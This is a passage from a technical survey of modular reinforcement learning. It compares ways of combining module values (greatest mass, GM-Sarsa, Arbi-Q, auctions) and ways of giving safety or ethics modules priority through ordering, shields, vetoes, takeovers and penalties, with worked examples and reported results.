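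The lemma applies to the bunny too. Ignoring a nearby wolf does no harm if the wolf lowers the food module's true values for all four moves by the same amount. But if the wolf blocks one route to the food and leaves another open, the food module wrongly gives both routes the same value. Marthi and colleagues describe a similar limit in the taxi problem. Once the taxi has a fuel gauge, different routes leave it with different amounts of fuel, so the driver can no longer ignore what happens after the current trip.

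### Greatest mass with Q-learning modules

Whitehead, Karlsson and Tenenberg introduced greatest mass in the 1993 chapter *Learning Multiple Goal Behavior via Task Decomposition and Dynamic Policy Merging*. Each of their modules was a Q-learner with one goal and a table covering part of the state. Kohri, Matsubayashi and Tokoro write in *An Adaptive Architecture for Modular Q-Learning* (1997) that Whitehead showed this design learned faster and needed less memory than a monolithic learner. They add that it may perform below the optimum because no module takes the others' goals into account.

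Kohri and colleagues used greatest mass in a pursuit game. Four hunters must surround a prey that moves at random on a 10-by-10 grid whose opposite edges are joined. Each hunter is a separate agent that can see a 5-by-5 square around itself. Every other animal is either on one of those 25 squares or out of sight, which makes 26 possibilities. A monolithic hunter must track the prey and three other hunters, which gives 26⁴ = 456,976 states, while a module that tracks the prey and one other hunter has 26² = 676 states.

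The researchers compared three kinds of hunter over 4,000 trials, repeated ten times. Monolithic hunters learned slowly. Hunters with three hand-designed modules, one for each of the other hunters, learned fastest. The third kind had four modules and searched for useful ones itself. Each module began by tracking one to three other animals chosen at random. Every 200 trials, the hunter kept the modules that had favoured the rewarded action often enough and gave the rest a new random selection of animals. After learning, this kind needed about 15 more steps per capture than hunters with hand-designed modules.

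A second experiment used two prey, and after 2,000 trials the reward switched from catching one to catching the other. Hunters with fixed, hand-designed modules captured the second prey poorly because those modules did not track it. The self-selecting hunters replaced their modules and recovered, but this took longer than their initial learning because their old values still drew them towards the first prey.

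These results are better evidence for using small modules than for adding their values. The modules in the pursuit game all learn from the same reward of 1 for a capture, so they have no separate goals. Their sum counts that reward several times, so the derivation above doesn't apply. The sum works more like an average of several incomplete estimates of one quantity, and good results with it don't show that greatest mass can settle a conflict between goals.

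### Q-decomposition and GM-Sarsa

Two research groups published nearly the same design in 2003, this time with modules that learn the values of the agent's actual policy. In Russell and Zimdars's version, called Q-decomposition, each module sends the arbiter a Q-value for every possible action. The arbiter only has to add these values, so it doesn't need to receive rewards, remember anything or observe the environment.

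Sprague and Ballard (2003), in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*, presented GM-Sarsa(0), in which GM stands for greatest mass and the zero means that each update looks only one step ahead. Simpkins and Isbell describe the two methods as equivalent. With sᵢ for the part of the state that module i observes, a time step of GM-Sarsa runs as follows:

1. The body carries out the current action, a.
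2. Each module receives its own reward, rᵢ, and observes its part of the new state, sᵢ′.
3. Each module reports Qᵢ(sᵢ′,b) for every action b.
4. The arbiter selects the next action, a′, which is the one with the largest sum, or occasionally a random one so that the agent keeps exploring.
5. Every module updates its value for the action just taken:

Qᵢ(sᵢ,a) ← Qᵢ(sᵢ,a) + α [rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(sᵢ′,a′) − Qᵢ(sᵢ,a)]

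All modules update using the same next action, a′, even those that give it a low value. When the arbiter selects a move away from the wolf, the food module updates towards its value for that move rather than for the move it values most. It therefore learns lower values for food in places that the agent tends to flee.

If every module observed the full state, adding up their updates would give

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

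where Q is the sum of the modules' values and r the sum of their rewards. This is the ordinary Sarsa update for a monolithic agent. With tables, a shared learning rate and starting values that add up to the same total, the modular and monolithic agents would make exactly the same choices at every step. Russell and Zimdars's result that Sarsa modules reach a globally optimal policy, while Q-learning modules do not, is easier to understand in this light. It also means that splitting the reward does not by itself make a table-based agent learn any faster. The gain has to come from letting modules ignore parts of the state, and Sprague and Ballard describe the solutions that GM-Sarsa finds as approximate.

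Separate values can also help a designer work out why an agent behaves badly, even where they don't speed up learning. A monolithic agent has only one value per action, which doesn't show which reward is responsible. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues build the same split into actor-critic methods, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value. They use the separate estimates to help designers improve an agent from one version to the next.

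### Reporting values instead of recommending actions

Russell and Zimdars argue that their design has advantages over designs in which modules only recommend actions. The main one is that an arbiter with access to all the values can find a compromise that no module would propose. Suppose the wolf is north of the bunny, and food lies to the north-east:

| Module | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
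| Food | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Wolf | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Sum | 10 | 16 | 10 |

The food module would recommend north and the wolf module south. An arbiter that must pick one of these recommendations sends the bunny either towards the wolf or away from the food. East gets most of the maximum value from each module, but an arbiter can find this out only if it sees the values of actions that neither module ranks first. The pure form of Humphrys's rule also selects east, because it uses the full list of values.

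A majority vote over recommendations also ignores how far each module's value for its recommended action exceeds its values for the others. In the three-module example, the modules recommend actions 1, 3 and 4, so the vote is tied. If C's value for action 3 rose from 19 to 21, action 3 would win by two votes to one. The result would be the same whether A's value for action 3 was 9 or 900 lower than its value for the action it recommends.

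Modules that report their values must all have the same set of actions, unlike the modules in W-learning, so that the values for each action can be added. The values must also be accurate for actions that a module would never choose. A module that controls the agent alone chooses well as long as its best action has the highest value, however wrong its other values are, but when values are added, an error in the value of its third choice can change what the agent does.

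### Whether module A should accept its loss

In the three-module example, the total for action 3 is only 1 point higher than the total for action 1. Its value is 9 points lower for module A, but 8 points higher for B and 2 points higher for C. If the three rewards are parts of one quantity, the agent should take action 3. For example, the owner of a delivery robot that earns money from three customers has no reason to care which customer the money comes from.

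The bunny's world is a case of this kind. Simpkins and Isbell score the bunny separately from the modules' rewards, but the two agree closely:

| Event in one step | Food module's reward | Wolf module's reward | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bunny finds food | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Neither food nor wolf | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The bunny meets the wolf | −0.1 | −1 | −1.1 | 0 |

The score for each event is 0.5 plus the sum of the two modules' rewards divided by 2.2. A policy that earns the largest sum of rewards therefore also earns the highest score, so greatest mass already has the right objective. This match depends on how large the designers made each module's rewards.

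The right objective does not guarantee good behaviour. In the maze experiment by Surmeli and Gross, the monolithic agent learned from the sum of the modules' rewards and scored far higher than the agent that added the modules' values. If the modules had met all the conditions for an exact sum and learned as well as the monolithic agent, the two scores should have been about the same. The gap must come from the modules' values or the weights on them, so it does not show that the sum of the rewards was the wrong thing to maximise.

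Humphrys's main objection to summing is that one module may suffer a permanent loss because the others' values outweigh its own. This objection is weaker when the conditions hold. If action 3 means that module A will never earn anything again, A's Q-value for action 3 already includes all those missing rewards. The sum therefore weighs A's loss against what B and C will gain, and giving A extra protection would count that loss twice.

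However, the sum gives too little weight to a permanent loss in two common situations. The first is when future rewards are heavily discounted. With the discount factor of 0.6 that Humphrys used, a reward of 100 ten steps away adds only about 0.6 to the present value. A designer who judges the agent by its average over thousands of steps, as he did, will care about losses that barely change the Q-values. The second is when one module's failure also ends the others' rewards. If a robot's battery runs flat, the robot can't clean either, but a dirt module that doesn't observe the battery will still predict dirt rewards at the usual rate. The sum then includes rewards that the robot will never collect. The designer can let every module observe the battery, which requires larger tables, or give the battery module a penalty large enough to cover what the others would lose.

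Adding values doesn't work for some goals. Greatest mass treats a value of 100 for one module and zero for nine others as equal to 10 for each of the ten. This is wrong for an animal that needs both food and water, because no amount of food makes up for having nothing to drink. Part of the problem disappears if the rewards depend on the animal's condition, so that a meal earns less when the animal is full. The rest comes from interactions between goals, as when a robot is rewarded only if it delivers both halves of an order. The designer can make the sum work again by adding a module that is rewarded for the complete order, but that module must observe everything relevant to both halves. The more the goals depend on one another, the closer such a module comes to being a monolithic agent.

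## Training a separate learner to arbitrate

Greatest mass finds the best policy only if the modules' rewards add up to what the designer wants, and the modules can't ensure this themselves. The bunny's food module learns which moves lead to food, but its rewards don't determine how many meals would make up for meeting the wolf. Simpkins and Isbell reason that the bunny eats and avoids the wolf for the same purpose, to live longer. They therefore give the arbiter its own reward, which measures how well the whole agent is doing, and the arbiter learns from results which module to follow in each state.

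In the three-module example, such an arbiter receives only the modules' preferred actions, not their twelve Q-values. It chooses action 1, 3 or 4 based on how well the agent has done after following each module's preference in that state. It can't choose action 2, because no module prefers it.

### Hierarchical Q-learning

The idea goes back to work on robot tasks that were too hard for a single learner. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks*, Lin (1993) has a person divide the task into elementary skills, because a good division requires a lot of knowledge about the task. The robot learns each skill and then learns to coordinate them. Lin's simulated robot learned the test task this way, but could not learn it as a single problem in a reasonable time.

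In the last step, another Q-learner acts as a switch. Its actions are the modules, so it stores Q(s,i), the total reward it expects after obeying module i in state s. If obeying module i brings a reward r for the whole task and leads to state s′, the Q-learning update is:

Q(s,i) ← Q(s,i) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,j) − Q(s,i)]

The maximum runs over all modules j. Humphrys, in *Multi-Module Reinforcement Learning*, considers Q(s,i) easier to learn than Q(s,a) because the modules already propose sensible actions. Even an untrained switch chooses between moves that serve some goal, while an untrained monolithic agent moves at random. Lin was mainly interested in subtasks that contribute to a larger task, but Humphrys applied the same switch to competing modules in his house robot, where it scored more than twice as much as the monolithic agent.

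Lin also estimated how much learning time dividing a task can save. In his model, a robot has to reach a goal on a grid of n squares, which takes a monolithic learner on the order of n² moves to learn. The divided learner splits the grid into regions, learns to reach the centre of each one from nearby, and then learns which centre to head for next. With the best number of regions, this takes about 55n^1.4 moves. Taken literally, these formulas give about 22 million moves instead of 100 million for a grid of 10,000 squares, but on grids below about 800 squares the divided learner needs more moves than the monolithic one. Its routes may also be longer than necessary because they pass through the centres. The model has only one goal, so the estimate doesn't cover modules whose goals conflict.

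### An arbiter with its own reward

Simpkins and Isbell's command arbitration algorithm, Arbi-Q, resembles Lin's switch, but the designer writes the arbiter's reward independently of the modules' rewards. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas had called for such a "benevolent dictator" in 2006, after arguing that no ideal voting rule for modules exists, but had not specified how it should decide. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, gives the algorithm in full. If the agent has just obeyed module m in state s, a time step runs as follows:

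1. The body carries out m's action, a.
2. The arbiter receives its reward, R, and observes the new state, s′. Each module receives its own reward and observes its part of s′.
3. The arbiter selects the next module, m′, usually the one with the highest value in s′ and occasionally a random one.
4. Module m′ selects the next action, a′, in the same way.
5. The arbiter updates its value for the module it obeyed:

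Q(s,m) ← Q(s,m) + α [R + γ Q(s′,m′) − Q(s,m)]

6. Every module updates its value for action a, using a′ as in GM-Sarsa.

The modules don't exchange information with each other or send the arbiter any numbers, so a programmer can combine modules even if different people wrote them using different reward scales. Simpkins built a programming language on this principle, in which an agent consists of a list of modules and one overall reward.

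Simpkins and Isbell compared Arbi-Q with GM-Sarsa in the bunny's world. The simulation never ends, because new food appears after each meal and the bunny reappears elsewhere after the wolf eats it. They rewarded the arbiter with the same score they used to judge performance, and interrupted training 100 times to measure the average score per step.

When the modules' rewards were similar in size, the two methods reached similar scores. The researchers then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, as if another programmer had written that module. GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q's score did not fall. Arbi-Q did equally well when its learners used Q-learning instead of Sarsa.

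Simpkins explains the difference with an example in which the food module's rewards grow tenfold instead. The bunny, the wolf and the food are in a row, in that order from left to right. Looking two steps ahead, and after correcting a small arithmetic slip in his figures, the values are:

| | Move right | Move left |
|---|---|---|
| Food module | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Wolf module | −0.40 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 1.57 |
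| Food module, rewards × 10 | 8.00 | 6.20 |
| New sum | 7.60 | 7.15 |

With the original sums, the bunny moves left to safety, but with the new ones it moves right, into the wolf. Arbi-Q's arbiter learns a value of 0.5 for following the food module here and 0.95 for following the wolf module, so the bunny moves left in both cases.

Arbi-Q resists rescaling by design because the arbiter receives only each module's preferred action. Multiplying a module's rewards by 10 also multiplies its Q-values by 10, so its preferred action stays the same. The experiment is more informative about the case with similar rewards, where Arbi-Q matched GM-Sarsa although it could only choose between two proposals. However, the experiment used only one small world with two modules. Simpkins and Isbell also left out their results for a monolithic learner, saying that Sprague and Ballard had already found GM-Sarsa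 better on this problem.

### Selecting modules by prediction error

Ring and Schaul subtract each module's predicted error from its value because their modules are too simple to learn the whole task alone. In their smallest test, the agent observes two binary digits and must move one way if they match and the other way if they differ. A linear module, which can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, can't represent this rule. It can still be right about some inputs, so the arbiter needs an estimate of where each module is reliable.

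Each module's score is its value minus its predicted error, and the module with the highest score takes control. A module with a value of 10 and a predicted error of 6 scores 4, so it loses to one with a value of 7 and a predicted error of 1, which scores 6. Subtracting the predicted error helps prevent a module from winning because it overestimates its value. Only the winning module then corrects its values, while all modules correct their error predictions. Over time, each module specialises in part of the task.

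In a larger test, the agent moved a 4-by-4-pixel window over a random black-and-white image to find five rewarded positions. The agent came closer to the maximum reward as the number of modules increased. Ring and Schaul could not construct a perfect solution by hand with fewer than eight modules.

This method suits a single goal that is too complex for any one module. In the house robot, however, the plug module might predict its small reward perfectly while the fire module cannot reliably predict how a fire will spread. Subtracting the errors would then put the fire module at a disadvantage.

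Xue and Alexandre (2022), in *Developmental Modular Reinforcement Learning*, instead give more weight to modules that predict the next state well. Their hunter chases four prey in turn on a 7-by-7 grid whose opposite edges join. Each prey moves in a different diagonal direction, which the modules have to predict. If the total error stays high, the system copies its most accurate module and trains the copy on the new situation.

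This system outperformed Arbi-Q, which Xue and Alexandre criticise for always taking its action from one module. Their system also outperformed a version of Arbi-Q that combines the modules' preferences, so this restriction is probably not the main reason for the gap. Their task favours selection by prediction error because the hunter has only one goal at a time and mainly needs to work out which kind of prey it is chasing.

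### Switching between trained policies

Recent systems often start with several trained policies and learn when to use each one. *Learning to Ball* (2025) does this for basketball moves. With the same basic policies, adding a learned high-level policy raised the rate of successful catches from 86.0% to 98.3% and the rate of successful shots from 67.4% to 91.8%. The high-level policy can blend the basic policies' outputs slightly, whereas Arbi-Q must choose one module's proposal. Too much blending would produce unnatural movements, so the training encourages one policy to dominate. Blending also requires actions that can be averaged, such as joint movements, so it doesn't help an agent that must choose between moving north and moving south.

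Tava (2025), in *Learning When to Switch*, applies Q-learning to a single decision. An agent in a maze first explores in a spiral and later switches to a standard search for the shortest path to its target. Every 50 steps, a learner with only 50 states chooses how much of the maze the agent should explore before switching, from 20% to 60%. The average times to reach the target were:

| Maze size | Never switching | Switching at 40% | Learned threshold |
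|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 14.2 s | 12.8 s | 11.0 s |
| 32 × 32 | 60.0 s | 45.8 s | 39.6 s |
| 64 × 64 | 359.2 s | 226.6 s | 160.6 s |

The learned threshold saved 23% to 55% compared with never switching, but only 14% to 29% compared with switching at 40%. Tava tested no other fixed threshold, so a better one might close some of the remaining gap. The reward also included a bonus for switching between 30% and 50%, which steered the learner toward that range.

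The agent can also compare policies by predicting where each would lead. In *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) start with six policies trained by different methods. The policies' values are not comparable, and one policy has none. At each decision, a learned model of the world simulates several steps under every policy. A single value function then scores the simulated states by their progress towards the goal. The agent follows the policy with the best score for a fixed number of steps before comparing them again.

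Across 18 sets of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, this method raised average success from 44% to 58%. The 44% is a demanding baseline because it comes from using the best single policy for each set, chosen with the test results already known. The improvement was largest where different policies were good at different stages. On tasks with two cubes, the best single policy succeeded in 36% of episodes and the combination in 69%. In one episode, control alternated between a policy that moved the empty gripper to the next cube and another that grasped and placed the cube. The first policy succeeded in only 5% of episodes when used alone. On one set of three-cube tasks, however, the method reduced success from 5% to 1%.

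All of these policies work towards the same overall task. The results are good evidence that an arbiter can combine complementary skills, but they don't test whether it can trade one goal off against another.

### When the arbiter commits too early

An arbiter that learns at the same time as its modules may settle on whichever is best at the start. *APC-RL* (Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork, 2026) reports this in a car-racing simulation with two policies that shared one reward. One policy started from about 30,000 recorded steps of imperfect human driving, and the other from nothing. A learned selector soon chose mostly the first because it did better initially. The second could eventually have become the better driver, but it was rarely used and so had little opportunity to improve.

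Rietz and colleagues replaced the selector with a softened highest-value rule, which needs no training and gives policies with higher estimated values a greater chance of control. They also let both policies learn from every step, regardless of which one had acted. With both changes, but not with either alone, the agent reached the best performance in about 30,000 steps. A single learner starting from scratch took about 250,000.

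Their rule works because both policies estimate the same reward. With separate rewards, it would have the same weakness as the original highest-value rule. A designer can also avoid the early bias by training the modules before the switch, as Lin did. Simpkins and Isbell mention this option for Arbi-Q.

### Auctions among learners

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the arbiter with an auction. Each bidder controls one action or one trained policy and learns what to bid for control in the current state. The highest bidder acts and pays the second-highest bid. In return it receives the reward for that step plus the discounted winning bid at the next step, so it can profit from bringing the agent closer to a distant reward. Chang and colleagues prove that if every bidder competes with an identical copy of itself, bidding their true Q-values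 is an equilibrium, meaning that no bidder can gain by changing only its own bid. The auction then selects the best action. Without the copies, a bidder can raise a winning bid at no extra cost, which inflates the previous winner's income. In a two-room navigation task, the auction learned to choose among three trained policies faster than a learned selector did, and adapted faster when the reward moved to a different goal. However, all the money comes from a single reward for the whole task. The bidders have no goals of their own, so their bids can't measure how much losing control would set back a separate goal, as W-values do.

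### Writing the global reward

If an arbiter has its own reward, someone has to write a single reward for everything the agent does, a task that modular designs were supposed to make unnecessary. Such a reward is harder to write than it looks. In the bunny's world, the arbiter earns 0.5 more for a meal than for an ordinary step, and 0.5 less for meeting the wolf. Ignoring discounting and the time each takes, one meal exactly offsets one death, which is strange for a reward meant to help the bunny live longer.

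Simpkins and Isbell suggest thinking of the arbiter's reward as the score in a video game, where the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts to earn points. This helps only if a suitable score exists. A better defence of using such a reward is that the other arbiters need a global judgement too. With greatest mass, the designer makes that judgement when setting the relative sizes of the modules' rewards, and Humphrys used a global score to find good reward strengths for W-learning. With a trained arbiter, the designer states the priorities in one place and doesn't have to revise them when a module's reward scale changes.

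A designer who has a global reward could use it to train a single agent without modules, so a learned arbiter is worthwhile only if choosing among modules is easier to learn than choosing among actions.

### What the arbiter has to observe

Part of the advantage disappears if the arbiter must observe the full state. For the bunny, the tables would have the following sizes:

| Design | Stored values |
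|---|---|
| Monolithic agent | 15,625 × 4 = 62,500 |
| Two modules with greatest mass | 2 × 625 × 4 = 5,000 |
| Two modules with Arbi-Q | 5,000 + 15,625 × 2 = 36,250 |

Greatest mass uses 92% less table space than the monolithic agent, and Arbi-Q uses 42% less. The arbiter's own table is smaller than the monolithic agent's only if there are fewer modules than actions. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge that their method may be a poor fit when there are nearly as many modules as actions and the arbiter can't ignore much of the state.

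The arbiter can often ignore much of the state, because the modules handle the details. If the bunny's arbiter observed only the number of moves to the food and to the wolf, each from 0 to 8, it would have at most 81 states. It could still learn to follow the wolf module when the wolf is close. But it could not distinguish food behind the wolf from food on the opposite side, so the bunny would sometimes flee when it could safely eat. A designer has to decide which distinctions matter, as when choosing what each module observes.

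### Replacing or adding a module

An arbiter's value for obeying a module depends on what that module does and on what the other modules will do later. If a programmer replaces the food module with one that takes different routes, the arbiter's old values may be wrong even in states where it obeys the wolf module. The arbiter has no learned values for a newly added module until it has tried it. Programmers can therefore reuse modules in Arbi-Q without rewriting them, but they can't always reuse the trained arbiter.

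Adding a module under greatest mass also requires the existing modules to relearn, because they use Sarsa to learn the values of the agent's joint policy, which the new module changes. With a trained arbiter, the designer can keep the existing modules fixed and retrain only the arbiter, which takes little training if the arbiter observes a small state.

Quan and colleagues' design needs even less relearning. Their world model and value function don't depend on which policies are available, so a designer can add a policy without retraining either, as long as the new policy uses the same states, actions and goals. But the agent has to simulate every policy at each decision, which adds 3 to 4 milliseconds per step with six policies. It can also choose badly if the simulation or the value function that scores it is inaccurate.

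## Giving safety or ethics modules priority or a veto

In the bunny's world, one meal offsets one death in the trained arbiter's reward. A designer can change that rate, but an arbiter that adds up rewards always has some rate, so enough food can outweigh a death. Many designers don't want to trade certain losses, such as an injured person, for any amount of task reward. They rank the module that guards against the loss above the others, or let it forbid actions, so that higher values from the other modules can't override it.

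Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that the best action for an agent's own interests can be morally wrong, so morality needs its own reward function. They also doubt that moral reasons are just numbers that can always be added up. These points support giving ethics its own module, but they don't settle whether that module should always override the others.

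### Fixed layers and ordered goals

The simplest kind of priority is a fixed order of modules, as in Rodney Brooks's layered robots, whose higher layers override lower ones. In his 1986 design, the bottom layer kept the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander and a third sent it to explore distant places. Humphrys notes that such schemes usually take considerable design effort, because a person has to work out what should override what. Brooks ordered his layers by sophistication rather than importance, so a designer who wants safety to come first has to put it at the top.

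A top module that always gets its favourite action will overrule the others even when it hardly matters to it. This may be one reason why a fixed order did so badly in Humphrys's house robot. Lexicographic learning keeps the order but lets the first module narrow the choice instead of making it. The name refers to dictionaries, which compare the second letters of two words only if the first letters are the same. With Q_G for the guard's values and Q_T for the task module's, the strict rule has two steps:

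1. Keep only the actions with the highest Q_G(s,a).
2. Among these, take the action with the highest Q_T(s,a).

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the example of a driverless taxi near a waiting passenger. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the taxi may not stop on the road because there is a parking spot nearby. The guard's value is minus the number of violations it expects:

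| Action | Task value | Guard's value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The guard removes the first and last actions, and the task module then chooses 50 km/h.

This works well because the two lawful actions are exactly tied, which is rare with learned values. If module B is the guard in the three-module example, its value of 9 for action 3 is the highest, so the first step leaves only that action and module A has no influence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the underlying assumption that the smallest increase in the first priority is worth more than a large increase in the second. Alcaraz adds that two values such as 0.999 and 0.998 may differ only because learning isn't finished, yet the strict rule would discard the action with the lower value.

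Designers can relax the first step in two ways. With a slack of δ, the guard keeps every action whose value is within δ of the best:

Q_G(s,a) ≥ max Q_G(s,b) − δ

With a threshold C, every action for which Q_G(s,a) ≥ C stays available, and if there are none, the agent takes the action with the highest Q_G. In the example, a slack of 6 and a threshold of 3 both leave actions 2 and 3, and A picks action 2. The two rules differ in dangerous states. If B's best action were worth −10, a slack of 6 would still allow an action worth −16, whereas a threshold of 3 would make the agent take the safest action.

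### Vetoes, takeovers and penalties

A shield lists the permitted actions for each state. Under the definition in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shielded agent keeps its original choice if that choice is on the list. Otherwise, a Q-learner takes the permitted action with the highest Q_T(s,a) in state s. If B forbids every action it values below 3, A cannot take actions 1 or 4, so it picks action 2. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when actions are continuous, such as the force of a robot's grip, a shield can instead adjust an unsafe action until it is permitted.

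The list can come from a model of the world or from written rules. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model. For an agent on a slippery path beside lava, software calculates the smallest achievable probability of ever falling in, and the shield uses the results to mark each action as allowed or forbidden before training starts. A normative supervisor derives the list from rules. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a small version of Pac-Man in which the agent has a duty to be "benevolent", and eating a person counts as a breach. Eating the ghost earns 200 points, but the agent can win without eating it and score up to 599.

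In a takeover, the guard checks only the action that the task module proposes. If the action is too risky, a separate recovery policy controls the body until the danger has passed. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, measure risk with a safety critic, a learner that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, Q_risk(s,a). The rule is:

- if Q_risk(s,a) ≤ ε for the proposed action a, carry it out;
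- otherwise, carry out the recovery policy's action.

In the three-module example, A proposes action 1. B's value for it is only 1, so B takes over, and if B also serves as the recovery policy, the agent takes action 3. The veto instead led to action 2 because it let A choose again. Letting B take over gives up more of the task, but it moves the agent away from danger, which A's second choice may not do.

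A takeover can also disrupt the task module's learning. If the module learns only from the actions carried out, it gets no feedback on its rejected proposals and may keep making them. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the result as if the proposed action had caused it. Without this relabelling, their agent rarely completed its task. The safety critic still has to learn from the action carried out, so *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a set of tools for testing safe driving methods, stores both actions.

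The last option is to stay with a sum and add a large penalty. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

Q_T(s,a) − λF(s,a)

where F is 1 for a forbidden action and 0 otherwise. With A as the task module and a penalty λ of 3, action 1 is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and still beats action 2, which is worth 6. With a penalty of 5, action 2 wins. But if the designer multiplied A's rewards by 10, the penalty would have to exceed 40.

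| Rule, with B as guard and A as task module | Actions left for A | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ordering | 3 | 3 |
| Ordering with slack 6 or threshold 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| Veto below 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| Takeover below 3 | none, once B takes over | 3 |
| Penalty of 3 | all | 1 |
| Penalty of 5 | all | 2 |

Alcaraz argues against penalties because no fixed penalty is large enough if the task reward has no upper limit. Limiting the reward solves only part of the problem. If an agent can earn at most 1 per step and its discount factor is 0.99, its total reward is at most 100. A penalty of 1,000 will then stop it from taking actions that are certain to cause immediate harm. But a 5% chance of that harm carries an expected penalty of only 50, so the agent will accept the risk for a gain of 60. A guard that forbids any risk above 1% would block the action.

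These methods overlap in practice, since a lexicographic order can be enforced partly through a penalty. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies such an order to whole policies that an agent learns from recorded data. The agent first learns to minimise the expected cost of violations, and then to maximise reward among policies whose expected cost stays within a budget. To stop the second phase from undoing the first, the method penalises cost and automatically increases the penalty's weight as long as the cost is over budget.

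### Guarding a robot arm while it learns

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, tested takeovers on a real robot arm that was learning to plug in a USB connector. The arm had to avoid certain areas of a motherboard and not press too hard. The recovery policy learned from 200 recordings of a person steering the arm out of trouble. The safety critic estimated both the risk of a violation and its own uncertainty, and the recovery policy took over if either was too high. Each method had three training sessions of three hours, followed by 50 test attempts per session. SERL and SAC are two existing learning methods without a guard:

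| Method | Success after training | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| SERL | 71% | 56 |
| SAC | 61% | 49 |
| SAC with a penalty | 70% | 37 |
| Takeover, older type of safety critic | 68% | 35 |
| Takeover, predicted risk only | 66% | 32 |
| Takeover, risk or uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

The full method was clearly the best, and the large improvement came from having the guard also take over when the critic had too little evidence to judge. When the guard used only predicted risk, the results were about the same as with a penalty. In two simulated tasks, the full method again had the highest success and the fewest unsafe events, although it still caused 154 in one and 310 in the other during training.

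Thananjeyan and colleagues had found a bigger advantage for takeovers based on risk alone. They compared their method with five others that trained a single policy for both task and safety, using penalties or constraints. In six simulated tasks, its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next-best method. On a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, the ratio was three times as high. The ratio can exaggerate the advantage of a method that makes very few violations, since going from four to two doubles it. But the main results show both counts for one simulated task, pulling a block out without toppling others, and there the best version of their method had the most successes and the fewest violations. The penalty methods were also more sensitive to their settings.

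### Ethics modules in text games and traffic

The evidence for ethics modules is more mixed. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games whose choices carry labels for harms such as killing and deception. They trained an agent to earn points in each of ten games. They also trained classifiers to recognise harmful choices and combined the two when the agent played:

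P(a) = (1 − α) P_task(a) + α P_ethics(a)

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing action a, and α is the weight of the ethics module. They compared the results with an earlier method that subtracts a penalty for harmful choices during training. Points are percentages of those available, and the other columns set random play at 100:

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
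| Task module alone | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Ethics module at half weight | 15.6 | 100 | 101 |
| Ethics module in full control | 11.9 | 95 | 50 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |

The penalty removed most of the extra violations and lowered the score by only 2 points. The ethics module at half weight removed slightly more violations but lost almost half the points. In full control, it reduced killing far more than the penalty did but scored no better than random play, which is unsurprising for a module that has learned nothing about winning. Each version of the ethics module targeted one type of harm, so the column for all violations understates its effect on that harm.

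These results come from mixing probabilities, which is a different rule from a veto, so they aren't evidence against one. With equal weights, if the task module gives a killing a probability of 0.9 and the ethics module gives it zero, the agent still chooses it 45% of the time. A veto would rule out the killing and leave the remaining choices to the task module. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) uses a learned switch in Pac-Man to choose between a policy that maximises points and one that learns constraints from demonstrations. The constraints have no fixed priority, so how reliably the agent obeys them depends on what the switch has learned.

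Alcaraz tested true ordering with a taxi on a 10-by-10 grid. The rules prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road, with some exceptions. After two million training steps, the taxi committed no violations and earned a reward of 77, out of a possible 79 without breaking the rules. It lost the 2 points because its input didn't show exactly when one part of the day ended and the next began. On another map, a short cut crossed one square of pavement. The strict agent went the long way round, while an agent allowed one violation took the short cut and earned more. The tests show that ordering can work with little loss of reward, but Alcaraz did not include a penalised agent, so the tests can't show that ordering works better than a penalty.

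### When every action breaks a rule

A veto may leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose B forbids every action it values below 3 and C forbids every action it values below 20. C permits only action 4, which B forbids. A normative supervisor then has to let the agent break a rule, and Alcaraz points out that the learner is badly prepared for this. It has tracked only its task reward, so it can't tell a minor violation from a serious one.

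His solution is to learn a violation value for every action, including forbidden ones. If every action has expected violations, the agent takes the one with the fewest. Priority over the task doesn't settle conflicts between guards, so those need a separate method. A designer can also rank the rules or give them weights. If B ranks above C in the example, actions 2 and 3 remain, C values them equally, and A picks action 2. If C ranks above B, the agent takes action 4. With weights, many small violations can outweigh a serious one, which brings back the trade-offs that the veto was meant to prevent.

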